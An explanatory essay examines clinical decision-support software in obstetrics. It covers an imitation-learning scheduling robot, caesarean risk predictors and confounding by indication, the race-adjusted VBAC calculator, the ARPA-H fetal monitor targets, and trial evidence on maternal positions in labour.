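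A doctor, a resource nurse and a labour nurse used the robot over three hours. They asked ten questions. Seven led to a successful exchange, and three failed because of background noise. The researchers don't report how good the seven suggestions were or whether anyone acted on them, so the pilot is evidence that the parts can work together on a real ward, but not much more. The users liked the robot. The doctor thought it would spread the work more evenly, and both nurses saw it mainly as a way to teach new staff.

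### What the press made of it

In 2016, several outlets gave the impression that the robot advised on surgery. Vice's *'Medical Robot Assistants' Are Helping Nurses Schedule Tasks in the Labor Ward* reported that it suggests "who should perform caesarian sections", and that nurses make split-second decisions about when to perform one. *Robot Helps Tricky Nurse Scheduling*, on the website HealthManagement.org, said it advised on "which nurse should do a C-section". Obstetricians perform caesareans, and nurses look after the patient and assist. The error probably comes from the ambiguous subtitle of the MIT News article, although the article itself correctly describes advice about which nurse to assign to a caesarean.

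Vice also quotes an exchange that shows the robot was advising on which room and nurse to assign. When someone asked it for an example of a bad decision, it proposed room 14 and a nurse called Kristen for a woman whose caesarean was already scheduled. The software can produce bad examples by choosing the candidate that wins the fewest comparisons. The robot had no part in the earlier decision to operate.

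The software could not have given useful advice on whether to operate, because its features included nothing about the baby's heart rate or the progress of labour. Molina and colleagues mention that players could order a caesarean or oxytocin in the simulation, but the researchers limited the software's recommendations to rooms and nurses. Some of them also wrote *Queueing theoretic analysis of labor and delivery* (Gombolay, Golen and colleagues), a separate study that played no part in the robot's suggestions. It deals with caesareans because they need different staff and beds from vaginal births.

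The Swaddle's *Artificial Intelligence Is Poised to Take Control of Delivery Rooms*, by two researchers at the University of Central Lancashire, makes a different mistake. It reports that the number of errors was similar "whether the robot was there or not", and asks why anyone would use a technology that is no better than human expertise. The question is reasonable, but it can't be answered from this experiment, because Gombolay and colleagues compared a robot's advice with the same kind of advice from a computer and had no group of nurses who worked without advice.

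Some of the coverage also described the research as if it had taken place in a hospital rather than a simulation. MIT News says the robot supported nurses and doctors "as they made decisions on a labor floor", and quotes CNN as saying that staff "carried out" 90% of its suggestions, though they did so in the simulation. In the same article, Gombolay says the robot could learn to coordinate a schedule on a real floor "just by watching humans doing the different tasks". Nobody has shown this, since the system learned scheduling only from the seven nurses' games.

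### Is an expert's choice good advice?

The case for trusting the robot's advice is that an expert would have chosen the same thing. This argument has four premises:

1. The nurses who supplied the training data were experts.
2. They chose in the simulation as they would have chosen on the ward.
3. The software recommends what they would have chosen.
4. What they would have chosen is good for the patients.

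There is decent evidence that the nurses were experts. The 13 resource nurses in Molina and colleagues' study had a median of 13.5 years in the role, although six did the job twice a month or less. The evidence that they played the simulation the way they work is weaker. Two thought it reflected real life very well, and the other 11 chose "somewhat well".

How faithfully the software copies the nurses depends a lot on which features it is given. When Gombolay and colleagues tried it with a group of labour nurses, it sometimes suggested a poor room for women with heart problems. One room on the floor had cardiac monitoring equipment, which the researchers didn't know until the nurses told them. More data would not have fixed the problem, because the software had no feature for the equipment and so couldn't learn why experts chose that room.

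A missing feature can also do some good. The doctor in the ward pilot said that in some hospitals junior nurses get the next patient, while senior nurses keep only one patient. The Boston software had no feature for seniority, so it couldn't have learned this custom directly, even from nurses who followed it.

The seven nurses may also have disagreed with one another. Gombolay and colleagues mention an earlier project that trained an autopilot on human pilots, who flew the same route in different ways, and its developers built a separate model for each pilot. The ward software pools data from all seven nurses, and a mixture of two sensible strategies isn't necessarily sensible. One nurse might keep a labour room empty for emergencies, while another might fill every room but keep a nurse free. Software that learned half of each strategy could leave the ward with no empty room and no free nurse.

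But the most important premise is that the experts' choices are good for patients. Imitation copes well with random mistakes because they mostly cancel out. In the artificial problems, Gombolay and colleagues made their mock expert choose at random 20% of the time, and after learning from 15 such schedules the software still scored at least 90%, both at picking the right task and at recognising when to do nothing. If all seven nurses have the same bad habit, however, every example supports it, and the software learns it as if it were expertise.

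Molina and colleagues found a pattern that could include such a habit. For each additional woman in the simulated waiting room, patients who needed a caesarean were moved to the operating room about 14 minutes later (95% confidence interval 3 to 26 minutes). The odds that a nurse would send a woman in early labour for a walk rose by 47% with each additional patient on the ward. Some of this must be unavoidable, because somebody has to wait when every nurse is busy. But the data don't separate unavoidable delays from those that a better plan would have prevented, and software that learned by imitation would copy both. It's unclear whether the Boston software did. In the trial with labour nurses, it gave advice only when a new patient arrived, so the trial couldn't have revealed a tendency to move patients to surgery late.

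Nurses and doctors accepted about 90% of the software's good suggestions in the simulation. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that a high acceptance rate doesn't make the advice good, but they offer three other reasons to think the advice was good. The algorithm had copied human decisions well in earlier work, a team of obstetricians and labour-ward professionals had reviewed what it learned, and Molina and colleagues had studied the strategies of the nurses in the data.

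The earlier work helps to show that the copy is accurate, but the dispute is about whether the nurses' decisions were right. The review is relevant to that, though the researchers give no figures from it, and reviewers from the same profession may well share the nurses' habits. In the study of strategies, Molina and colleagues gave the players no goal except to decide as they would in real life, and did not measure what happened to mothers or babies. Their study describes what the nurses did without showing that it was right, and the delays it found are, if anything, a reason for caution.

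The same method beat the average player's score in 12 of 16 scenarios of a video game about defending a ship from missiles. It did so because the game is scored, which let Gombolay and colleagues train the software only on games in which the player saved the ship. The labour ward has no agreed score, so the researchers couldn't pick out the nurses' best shifts in the same way.

A more modest version of the argument seems sound to me as far as it goes. A system that imitates experienced nurses could help someone less experienced, even if it copies some of the nurses' faults.

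The advice then only has to be better than what the nurse on duty would do without it. This fits the two nurses' idea of using the robot for teaching, but the argument is weaker for using it in other hospitals. MIT News quotes the engineer Dana Kulić, who hopes that good solutions will spread quickly from research hospitals to regional ones, but imitation would spread a research hospital's bad habits just as quickly. The Boston unit also handles about 5,000 births a year, and its habits may suit only wards of that size.

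### Later scheduling models

To improve on the experts, Gombolay and colleagues give the imitator's schedule to a branch-and-bound search as a starting point. The search can then discard every plan that is provably worse than that schedule, and it found the best possible schedules up to 9.5 times faster than it did without the starting point. However, the method needs an objective for comparing schedules, and they tested it on the missile game and artificial problems, not on the labour ward.

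*Creating Coherence-Based Nurse Planning in the Perinatology Care System* treats obstetrics and newborn care as one system. It predicts the demand for care over the next eight hours or so and moves nurses between departments for the next shift, whereas the Boston software looked at one department and made one assignment at a time. Planning for the departments together matters because the obstetric department in the study turned expectant mothers away when the newborn unit was full. But some of the babies in that unit were only waiting to go home, and moving nurses doesn't free their beds.

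Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi (2026), in *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots*, schedule nurses together with robots that carry supplies or disinfect rooms. Their model includes nurses' skills, night shifts, overtime and the robots' batteries. It also includes the time that nurses spend supervising robots, which was one of Gombolay and colleagues' original worries. In simplified form, each ward has to satisfy:

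nurse time − supervision time + work the robots take over + shortage ≥ care required

If a robot takes over 0.3 of a nurse's support work and needs 0.1 of a nurse to supervise it, the ward gains 0.2 of a nurse. For specialised clinical skills, the model sets the work a robot can take over to zero, so a robot can worsen a shortage of intensive-care nurses if one of them has to supervise it.

The model replaces the unknown objective with two explicit ones, keeping the weighted shortage of care low and limiting operational burdens such as overtime and uneven workloads. Anyone can inspect and dispute the weights, which is harder with a decision tree trained on 3,000 choices. But somebody still has to decide how much a missing senior nurse matters compared with a missed delivery of supplies. The model also plans whole shifts, so it wouldn't help a resource nurse decide who should care for a woman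 who has just arrived.

In one test, scheduling nurses and robots together left a total shortage of 53.70, compared with 58.03 when the model scheduled nurses first and robots afterwards, and 59.46 with nurses alone. The test used a synthetic hospital, with no patient records or real staff data. The researchers call their results numerical verification and do not claim any clinical benefit.

Researchers can run studies on a live labour ward, at least for simpler tools. Raghuraman, Lawlor and colleagues (2026), in *Oral Concurrent Session 9*, describe a 24-month study of riskLD, which alerts staff to women who need prompt treatment for severe high blood pressure or an infection of the womb. They tracked how often treatment started more than an hour late, before and after the hospital introduced the alerts. A similar study could test a scheduling system by measuring, among other things, the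 time from the decision to operate until the woman reaches the operating room.

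## Predicting a caesarean and recommending one

Some software estimates how likely a woman is to have a caesarean. It was trained on the records of earlier women, and obstetricians' judgement largely determined which of them had surgery. The software therefore predicts what obstetricians do, which may differ from what they should do, and a high estimate can be mistaken for advice to operate. The Boston scheduling software was designed to imitate experts, and a caesarean predictor does much the same, although this is less obvious.

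Suppose obstetricians at one hospital usually suggest a caesarean after two hours without progress, and those at another after four. The same software, trained separately at each hospital, will give the same woman two different risks of a caesarean. Both forecasts can be correct, but neither shows whether she and her baby would be better off with the operation.

### Two women with the same risk

Let X stand for everything the staff know about a woman, C for whether she has a caesarean, and Y for whether she or her baby comes to serious harm. A caesarean predictor estimates:

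risk prediction = P(C = 1 | X = x)

This is the share of women like her who have a caesarean under the usual care. A model can also predict harm under the usual care, P(Y = 1 | X = x). An obstetrician who is deciding whether to operate needs something else:

treatment effect = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x)

Here Y₁ is the outcome if she has the operation now, and Y₀ is the outcome if labour continues. A negative effect means the operation prevents harm. Each woman either has the operation or doesn't, so no hospital record contains both outcomes for the same woman.

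Here is an invented example of two women with the same predicted risk.

| | Farah | Grace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted chance of a caesarean | 40% | 40% |
| Risk of serious harm if labour continues | 4% | 1% |
| Risk of serious harm with a caesarean | 1% | 1.5% |
| Treatment effect | −3 percentage points | +0.5 percentage points |
| Effect of operating on 1,000 women like her | 30 fewer cases of harm | 5 more cases of harm |

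Farah's baby might have the kind of heart trace that obstetricians disagree about, so only 40% of them would operate, although all of them should. Grace might be in a slow but healthy labour at a hospital where many obstetricians prefer not to wait. A program that recommends surgery whenever the predicted chance of a caesarean is above 30% would recommend it to both women, while a threshold of 50% would mean recommending it to neither. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because 40% is already correct for both.

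A hospital's results could even improve after it adopts such a program. Suppose it treats equal numbers of women like Farah and women like Grace, and currently operates on a random 40% of each group. Harm occurs in 2.8% of labours like Farah's and 1.2% of those like Grace's, or 2% overall. If the hospital operates on all of the women, the overall rate falls to 1.25%, but women like Grace are worse off and have all had an operation they didn't need. Operating only on women like Farah would lower the overall rate to 1%.

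The example also treats harm as a single quantity. In practice, someone has to decide how an infected wound compares with an injury to the baby's brain, and the woman may weigh them differently from her obstetrician.

### Why hospital records mislead

Comparing women who had a caesarean with women who didn't gives a biased estimate of the treatment effect. Obstetricians operate when they are worried, so the women who have surgery were already at higher risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome.

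In this second invented example, surgery halves the risk of harm for every woman.

| Heart trace | Caesarean | No caesarean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worrying | 1,600 women, 64 harmed (4%) | 400 women, 32 harmed (8%) |
| Reassuring | 400 women, 2 harmed (0.5%) | 7,600 women, 76 harmed (1%) |
| All | 2,000 women, 66 harmed (3.3%) | 8,000 women, 108 harmed (1.35%) |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that surgery more than doubles the risk.

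Comparing women with similar traces works here because only the trace affects both the decision and the outcome. On a real ward, an obstetrician also responds to unrecorded signs, such as how exhausted the woman looks or how concerned the midwife sounds. The comparison also needs women in each group who had surgery and women who didn't, but almost everyone with the worst traces has surgery. Assigning treatment at random avoids both problems, though no obstetrician would agree to it for a baby in obvious danger.

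Good care also makes models underestimate the risk of harm. Suppose 100 babies show the same alarming pattern. Obstetricians deliver 90 of them by immediate caesarean, and 3 of those have acidic blood at birth. Labour continues for the other 10, and 6 of those have acidic blood. A model trained on these records will predict a 9% risk for the pattern. If the 10 were typical, the risk without a caesarean is closer to 60%. Staff who waited because of the 9% figure would be withholding the caesareans that kept it low.

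### What models learn from the heart trace

The oldest programs apply written rules to the cardiotocograph (CTG). The Moyo, a strap-on monitor that Engan, Kanwal and colleagues (2026) used in *FHRFormer*, has a very simple rule. It alerts staff if the baby's heart rate stays outside 110 to 160 beats a minute for ten minutes, or outside 100 to 180 for three. More elaborate programs measure the baseline, variability and decelerations, then apply a guideline's definitions. They need little or no training data, but they can be no better than the guideline. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that in early tests one of these programs, Omniview-SisPorto, agreed with clinicians on 87% of contractions, 71% of accelerations (temporary rises in heart rate) and 68% of decelerations. They also cite a review that compared using such programs to adding a "second evaluator with similar instructions". That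 may help explain why INFANT, which was good at detecting abnormal traces, did not improve outcomes in a large trial.

Newer programs mostly use neural networks, which find patterns in examples instead of following written rules. Some learn to label traces as clinicians do. Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a novel artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting fetal heart rate*, trained one for the monitor manufacturer GE HealthCare on traces that experienced nurses had labelled. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assistant Cardiotocography*, did something similar with a Chinese company, Charmmirael Biotech, but first trained their network on a large set of unlabelled recordings.

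Other models learn from what happened to the baby. The largest one that O'Sullivan and colleagues review was trained on more than 35,000 births to predict acidic blood or severe compromise, which included stillbirth, death and admission to intensive care. In *PRISM-CTG*, Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first pretrained a network so that it learned general patterns before being given a medical question. They hid parts of each recording and trained the network to fill them in, and to predict the mother's age, the length of the pregnancy and the time left until birth. They then kept the network unchanged and trained only a simple final layer for each medical question.

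The table uses several measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a program finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the program's detections that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

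| Program | Training data | What it predicts | Result | Test at another hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pardasani and colleagues | 1,600 ten-minute traces from 19 US birth centres | Clinicians' markings | F1 0.868 for contractions, 0.803 for accelerations, 0.520 for decelerations | No, test traces came from the same centres |
| Wang and colleagues | 558,412 unlabelled and 7,266 expert-reviewed entries | Clinicians' markings | Decelerations: sensitivity 89%, specificity 88%. Accelerations: 62.5% and 92% | No, test traces came from the same annotated data |
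| Network in O’Sullivan and colleagues' review | 35,429 births | Acidic blood or severe compromise | Sensitivity 50%, specificity 86% | The review describes only a retrospective analysis |
| Wong and colleagues | 51,336 pregnancies for pretraining, then a smaller set for each question | Acidic blood | AUC 0.883 on Czech recordings, 0.806 on French ones | Yes |
| Wong and colleagues | As above | Caesarean | AUC 0.731 before labour, 0.911 during labour | No |

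The two programs that learned clinicians' markings are hard to compare because the researchers scored them differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose the amount of overlap with an expert's marking that gave the best sensitivity and specificity. The GE HealthCare result for decelerations is poor, even though the test was probably easy. Pardasani and colleagues asked two further clinicians to check each set of labels. Both rejected the labels on 1,188 of 4,200 traces, and the main test used only the 591 traces on which both accepted them. Larger networks learned the training traces too closely, which the researchers attribute to disagreement among the experts.

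Training on outcomes avoids copying clinicians' readings, but it has other problems. Brain injury from lack of oxygen is so rare that O'Sullivan and colleagues estimate researchers would need over 30,000 births to collect about 100 cases. Most researchers therefore use the acidity of the baby's blood instead, which doesn't always match how the baby fares. The blood result is also a single label for hours of recording, so if the umbilical cord slipped in the last ten minutes, the software still treats everything before that as an example of a baby in trouble. Small studies can also overstate accuracy. In the same review, a study of 45 births reports an AUC of 0.87 from one feature of the heart rate, while a study of 7,568 births reports 0.665 from another.

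The network trained on 35,000 births flagged 50% of the compromised babies and 14% of the others, whereas staff intervened for 31% and 15%. The comparison unfairly favours the network, because a caesarean that comes in time produces a healthy baby and so counts as a false alarm. Nobody knows how many of the 15% were babies saved this way. The network would also raise many false alarms. If 1 baby in 100 is compromised, then in 10,000 births it would flag 50 compromised babies and 1,386 others, so about 1 alert in 29 would be correct.

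Timing is another weakness. McCoy and colleagues tested their model on Czech recordings as well as their own, and Devoe considers it the most accurate of its kind. It uses the last 30 minutes before birth, but during labour nobody knows which 30 minutes will be the last, and by then it may be too late to prevent an injury. Devoe criticises these systems for being better at recognising a compromised baby afterwards than at warning staff while there is time to act.

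The AUC of 0.911 for caesareans during labour is the highest in the table, but some of it may come from signs unrelated to whether surgery was needed. If recordings run until the birth, those of vaginal births include the mother's pushing, which changes the trace, while those of caesareans done before the cervix is fully open do not. Software that detected pushing would score well but be useless to an obstetrician who has to decide an hour earlier. Wong and colleagues tested their acidity predictions across countries by training on the Czech recordings and testing on the French ones, and vice versa. Their network did better than the best conventional alternatives. They didn't do the same for caesareans, where a change of hospital should matter more because obstetricians' habits differ as well as the patients.

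Those habits still influence pretraining to some extent, because the network learned to predict, among other things, the time left until birth, which depends partly on when obstetricians chose to induce labour or operate. Fewer than 1% of the pretraining recordings came from labour, and nearly all the others came from Oxfordshire.

Engan and colleagues eventually want to identify when a caesarean is needed, but their immediate goal is more modest. They trained a network on 4,486 labours at three Tanzanian hospitals to forecast the next stretch of the baby's heart rate and to fill gaps in the recording, which occur when the mother moves and the sensor slips. The training and test sets both included labours from all three hospitals, so the test doesn't show how well the network would work at a fourth. The filled gaps are also only guesses, so if the baby's heart slowed while the sensor was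 loose, a plausible reconstruction could hide it.

### The progress of labour

An obstetrician considering a caesarean for slow labour wants to know whether the woman would give birth vaginally if they waited. The simplest labour-progress model is a fixed rule, such as NICE's rule for suspecting delay. A statistical model compares the woman with earlier women at the same stage and estimates how much longer she needs.

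Obstetricians end many slow labours with a caesarean. Suppose 20 women make no progress for four hours and 15 of them then have a caesarean. The records show how long the other five took to give birth, but those five may have had the best prospects. The obstetrician needs to know how many of the 15 would have given birth vaginally with two more hours, and the records can't show that.

Wong and colleagues also used recordings made before labour to predict how close a woman was to giving birth, with an AUC of 0.824. This forecasts when birth will happen under usual care, so it has the same limitation.

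Ultrasound measurements don't depend on what obstetricians decided. A probe shows the baby's head and the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the mother's pelvis. The angle of progression is the angle between the long axis of that joint and a line from its lower edge that just touches the baby's skull. The head–symphysis distance is measured from the same edge to the nearest point of the skull, at right angles to the joint's long axis. As the head comes down, the angle widens and the distance shrinks.

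Taking these measurements by hand requires training and time. *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to automate them, using 774 videos from three hospitals. The software has to pick a usable frame, outline the head and the joint, and calculate the angle and distance. An error at any step carries over into the result, and the joint is hard to outline because it is small and often blurred. The organisers call the results promising but say the research is at an early stage and needs more work before clinical use.

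None of this software was trained to predict a caesarean, which is a strength because the accuracy of the angle it reports doesn't depend on what the obstetrician did next. However, when researchers use the angle to predict who will give birth vaginally, the data again reflect obstetricians' decisions.

### The calculator that used race

A caesarean predictor has already influenced what doctors offer patients. A woman who has had a caesarean can usually plan another or attempt labour, which ends in either a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) or an unplanned caesarean. According to *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms*, American doctors expected these women to have another caesarean until evidence from the mid-1980s suggested that labour could be safe for some. In 2007, the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, a federally funded US research group, published a calculator to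 help doctors judge whether labour was a reasonable option. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed the calculator.

*Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* lists what the doctor entered into the calculator: the woman's age, body mass index, any earlier vaginal births, whether any of those had followed a caesarean, the reason for her earlier caesarean, and her race and ethnicity. The calculator returned the probability of a VBAC, which for a woman who attempts labour is 100% minus the probability of a caesarean.

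The calculator gave Black or Hispanic women a lower probability of success than otherwise identical women. If this reduction halved the odds of success, for example, a probability of 70% would become 54%. At a clinic that encourages labour only above 60%, the reduction alone would change the advice.

The calculator's developers had presumably found lower success rates among Black and Hispanic women in their data. But labour counts as successful only if it ends in a vaginal birth, so the rate partly depends on how soon obstetricians decide to operate. If they operated sooner on Black women, the calculator treated the effect of their decisions as a characteristic of the patient. Advice based on it could then lead more Black women to have a planned caesarean, and those who still attempted labour would have doctors who expected it to fail.

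The network published a version without race in 2021. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes this as part of a wider move away from race-based medicine, but argues that data on race can be useful for correcting an inequity. *Automating Racism*, a study based on interviews with patients and clinicians, reports that removing race may not have made the predictions less accurate. It also notes that the new calculator treats every earlier caesarean as clinically necessary, although Black and Hispanic women may have more unnecessary first caesareans. With better care the first time, those women would not have needed a calculation about whether they could labour safely.

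It is unclear how often the calculator changed what women were offered. Most of the interviews in *Automating Racism* came from two sites in northern California that didn't use a cutoff score, so they provide little evidence about places that did. Not everyone adopts a revised version once it is published. In 2022, NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system with about 25,000 births a year, began a programme that included a survey of whether its clinicians knew about the new version.

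Even a perfectly fair prediction of VBAC would be only part of what the woman needs. Her risk of serious complications if she plans to labour is:

risk with planned labour = p × (risk with a VBAC) + (1 − p) × (risk with an unplanned caesarean)

where p is the calculator's result. She has to compare this with the risk of a planned caesarean. Suppose the risk is 0.5% with a VBAC and 2% with an unplanned caesarean. At p = 54%, planned labour carries a risk of about 1.2%. That is worse than a planned caesarean with a risk of 1% and better than one with a risk of 1.4%. Two women with the same probability of success should therefore sometimes get different advice.

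The risk of a planned caesarean seems to vary between groups. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that Black and Latina women had more severe complications after a planned repeat caesarean than after a VBAC, while for white women the rates were similar. If the surgery caused this difference, the 2007 calculator discouraged labour most in the groups with the most to gain from a VBAC. The study is observational, though, and nobody can choose a VBAC in advance, so a fair comparison would set planned caesareans against all attempts at labour, including those that ended in surgery.

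### A monitor that recommends the next step

In June 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, announced eight teams for Making Obstetrics Care Smart, a four-year, $90.7 million programme that goes beyond prediction. Three teams are developing a test for use on admission that should show which babies are likely to run short of oxygen. The other five are working on parts of a wireless monitor that measures the baby's condition during labour and recommends what to do.

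Columbia University and Dartmouth College jointly run HARMONI, one of the five projects, with up to $5 million for the first year. Dartmouth (2026) describes a belt that records contractions and the baby's heartbeat and movements, and a sensor on the mother's ear that tracks her vital signs. Software will combine the data from both devices and suggest the underlying cause of a problem and the next steps. Columbia Engineering's *Columbia University to Lead ARPA-H-Funded Effort to Transform Childbirth* (2026) calls this real-time clinical decision support. A larger team led by Carnegie Mellon University has similar aims and an award of up to $39.3 million over four years, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a member of that team.

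Finding the cause would be useful because it determines the remedy. If contractions are too frequent, staff can reduce the oxytocin, and if the mother's blood pressure has dropped, they can raise it. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Making Obstetric Care Smart* (2025), the call for proposals, says that staff who don't know the cause often try everything at once. Tam Vu, the lead researcher at Dartmouth, stresses that HARMONI will give a consistent answer where two clinicians might disagree. Software can easily be consistent, but its answers can still be wrong.

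The December 2025 version of the call set these minimum targets for the monitor:

| | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in detecting lack of oxygen | 85% | 93% | 98% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Suspected episodes that the suggested step resolves | No target | 60% | 85% |

The final targets for sensitivity and specificity are far higher than any in the earlier table. The accuracy target adds little, because if 1 baby in 100 is short of oxygen, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

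ARPA-H wants teams to judge the monitor against the acidity of blood from the umbilical cord, unless they can justify another measure. Staff take that blood at birth, so it can confirm an alarm in the last few minutes of labour but not one from three hours earlier, because the baby may have recovered in the meantime. Checking whether the software named the right cause will be harder still, as often no test can establish the cause afterwards.

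The admission test has a problem closer to the one this section began with. ARPA-H lists the complications that the test should predict, and one of them is a caesarean for suspected lack of oxygen before the cervix is 6 cm open. A test that learns from this list will partly learn when obstetricians become worried enough to operate, although the programme exists because the agency doesn't trust that judgement. (The call lets teams propose a different list.)

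The target for resolved episodes comes closest to measuring a treatment effect, but it has no comparison. Many worrying traces improve without treatment. If 75% of episodes would have resolved anyway, a monitor that reaches 85% has helped with one episode in ten. The monitor would also have to do at least as well as staff who try every remedy at once.

The call allows a caesarean as one of the suggested steps but leaves it out of this calculation. This is sensible because delivery always ends a shortage of oxygen in the womb, so a monitor that recommended surgery every time would otherwise score 100%. But the exclusion may create a loophole. Suppose simpler remedies resolve 70 of 100 episodes. If the software recommends a caesarean in 20 of the other 30 and the researchers drop those 20 from the count, the score rises from 70% to 87.5% and meets the target. More importantly, the target then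 provides no evidence about the recommendation to operate, which has the most serious consequences.

ARPA-H says that American doctors perform about 83,000 unnecessary caesareans a year because they lack reliable data on the baby's oxygen. Calling a caesarean unnecessary means claiming that mother and baby would have done as well without it, and the agency doesn't explain in its announcement how it worked this out. Some of its other figures look high. It says that 134,000 babies born at term each year suffer severe lack of oxygen, and nearly a quarter of them die or have neurological complications. With about 4 million births a year, those deaths and complications would affect roughly 8 in every 1,000 babies. O'Sullivan and colleagues put the rate of brain disturbance from lack of oxygen at 1 to 3 per 1,000. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

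To justify using a monitor to recommend caesareans, researchers would have to show that women do better with surgery than with waiting when it recommends surgery, and that they do no worse by waiting when it recommends waiting. The monitor would have to detect lack of oxygen accurately to meet either condition, but accurate detection alone would not show that it meets them.

An observational study of 800 women examined the Fetal Reserve Index, the score that Devoe is helping to develop. Emergency caesareans and instrumental births were much rarer when staff used the score to decide when to help the baby recover in the womb (4.0%, compared with 17.3% without it). The difference may well be partly real, but all 800 women had normal outcomes, so the comparison can't show whether avoiding surgery harmed any babies.

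The ARPA-H teams are a long way from this kind of test. Kate Arnold, the obstetrician who manages the programme, said in November 2026 that the teams would start combining the new signals into a single result in June 2027. She presented no patient outcomes, according to Health Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026). The programme is due to end with phase 1 clinical trials, which are usually too small to show whether a new technology reduces harm to mothers and babies.

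## Advice on how a patient's body should be positioned

Advice on how to position a woman may need as much evidence as advice to perform a caesarean, even though staff can turn her onto her other side in a minute and can't undo the operation. The harm from a bad position may appear only hours or days later, and the position that staff usually choose isn't always the best one.

### What a bad position can do

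Lying flat can lower a heavily pregnant woman's blood pressure because the womb presses on her two largest blood vessels, the aorta and the vena cava. The vena cava carries blood from the lower body back to the heart, so squeezing it leaves the heart with less blood to pump. A spinal anaesthetic makes this worse by relaxing blood vessels, so blood pools in the lower body. According to *Effect of Maternal Table Tilt During Cesarean Delivery Under Spinal Anesthesia*, blood pressure used to drop in up to 70–80% of caesareans under a spinal when staff did nothing to prevent it.

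A patient who lies still for too long can develop a pressure injury (a bedsore), usually where a bone is close to the skin. *Wearable devices for patient monitoring in the intensive care unit* gives rates of 3% to 37% in studies of patient turning. The damage may not be visible for a few days.

A position that stretches or squeezes a nerve can injure it. Silva, Pinhati and colleagues (2024) put the rate of nerve injury in keyhole gynaecological operations at 0.16% in *Patient positioning in minimally invasive gynecologic surgery*. Legs that spend hours in stirrups can develop compartment syndrome, in which the pressure inside a muscle rises until blood can't get in and the tissue dies. This happens in 0.028% of gynaecological operations, but in up to 0.38% of those longer than three hours.

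For robotic surgery on the pelvis, the team usually tilts the table 25° to 45° head-down, which is called the steep Trendelenburg position. Gravity then pulls the bowel out of the surgeon's way, but it also pulls the patient along the table. At 30° this force equals half the patient's weight (sin 30° = 0.5), and at 16° just over a quarter. In tests that Silva and colleagues cite, patients slid an average of 1 to 4.5 cm, depending on what held them in place. The tilt also raises the pressure inside the eyes. *The Impact of Steep Trendelenburg Position on Intraocular Pressure* gives the normal range as 10 to 21 mmHg and links higher pressures to glaucoma and loss of vision. *Postoperative Patient-Reported Visual Symptoms After Robot-Assisted Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy in Steep Trendelenburg* reports that few patients are known to have lost their sight after robotic surgery.

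In *Survey of anesthesiologists’ practices related to steep Trendelenburg positioning in the USA* (2018), Souki, Rodriguez-Blanco and colleagues report that 63 of the 290 anaesthetists who replied had seen at least one complication. The most common was swelling of the face and airway, and eight respondents reported a patient sliding off the table. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. The researchers note that 7.9% of respondents had seen a nerve or muscle injury, close to published rates of 5% to 6.6%, and suggest that this may help validate the survey. But 7.9% is a share of anaesthetists, each of whom has treated many patients, so it can't confirm a rate per patient.

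### Positions in labour

Women without an epidural seem to do better upright. Across 15 trials summarised in *Evaluating the effects of maternal positions in childbirth*, the first stage of labour was on average 1 hour 22 minutes shorter for women who were upright than for those who lay down, though the size of the difference varied widely between trials. *Optimizing maternal autonomy in second-stage labor* reports that international guidelines favour upright positions for the second stage but encourage women to choose their own.

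An epidural seems to change which position is best. *Upright versus lying down position in second stage of labour* (2017) reports BUMPES, a trial in 41 British hospitals. Its main analysis covers 3,093 women having their first baby with a low-dose epidural, which leaves some movement in the legs. Once a woman's cervix was fully open, a computer randomly assigned her either to stay as upright as she could (for example, standing, kneeling or sitting bolt upright) or to lie on her left or right side.

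In the upright group, 35.2% gave birth without instruments or surgery, compared with 41.1% in the lying-down group. One more woman avoids instruments or surgery for every 17 (95% confidence interval 11 to 40) who lie down. The women and midwives knew who was in which group, but many midwives probably favoured upright positions, so their expectations should have biased the result towards the upright group.

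The researchers found no clear disadvantage to lying down, though 17 babies in the lying-down group had acidic blood at birth, compared with six in the upright group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and staff left more than a third of the babies untested, but the trial can't rule out a small added risk.

Software that had learned from midwives before BUMPES, as the Boston system learned from nurses, would probably have recommended being upright, the worse position. At the time, NICE told midwives to encourage women with an epidural to be upright, and midwives recorded 62% of the women in the trial as upright just before they joined. Some midwives may have recorded the position after the computer had assigned one, but this can't explain the majority, because 57% of the women assigned to lie down were also recorded as upright.

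Training the software on outcomes might not have helped, because hospital records of position have the same confounding by indication as records of caesareans. When women in the upright group of BUMPES changed position while pushing, they did so for purely clinical reasons in 61% of cases, compared with 31% in the lying-down group. A midwife might ask a woman to lie down because the baby's heart rate has dropped. Staff also put women on their backs, with their legs in stirrups, for a forceps birth. Lying down would therefore be associated with difficult births in ordinary records. BUMPES avoided this problem by comparing women according to the position the computer had assigned, whatever they did afterwards.

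Midwives could hardly have noticed the difference from experience. A midwife who looked after 50 of these women upright and 50 lying down would see, on average, only three more spontaneous births among those lying down. The researchers calculated that they needed 3,000 women to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points.

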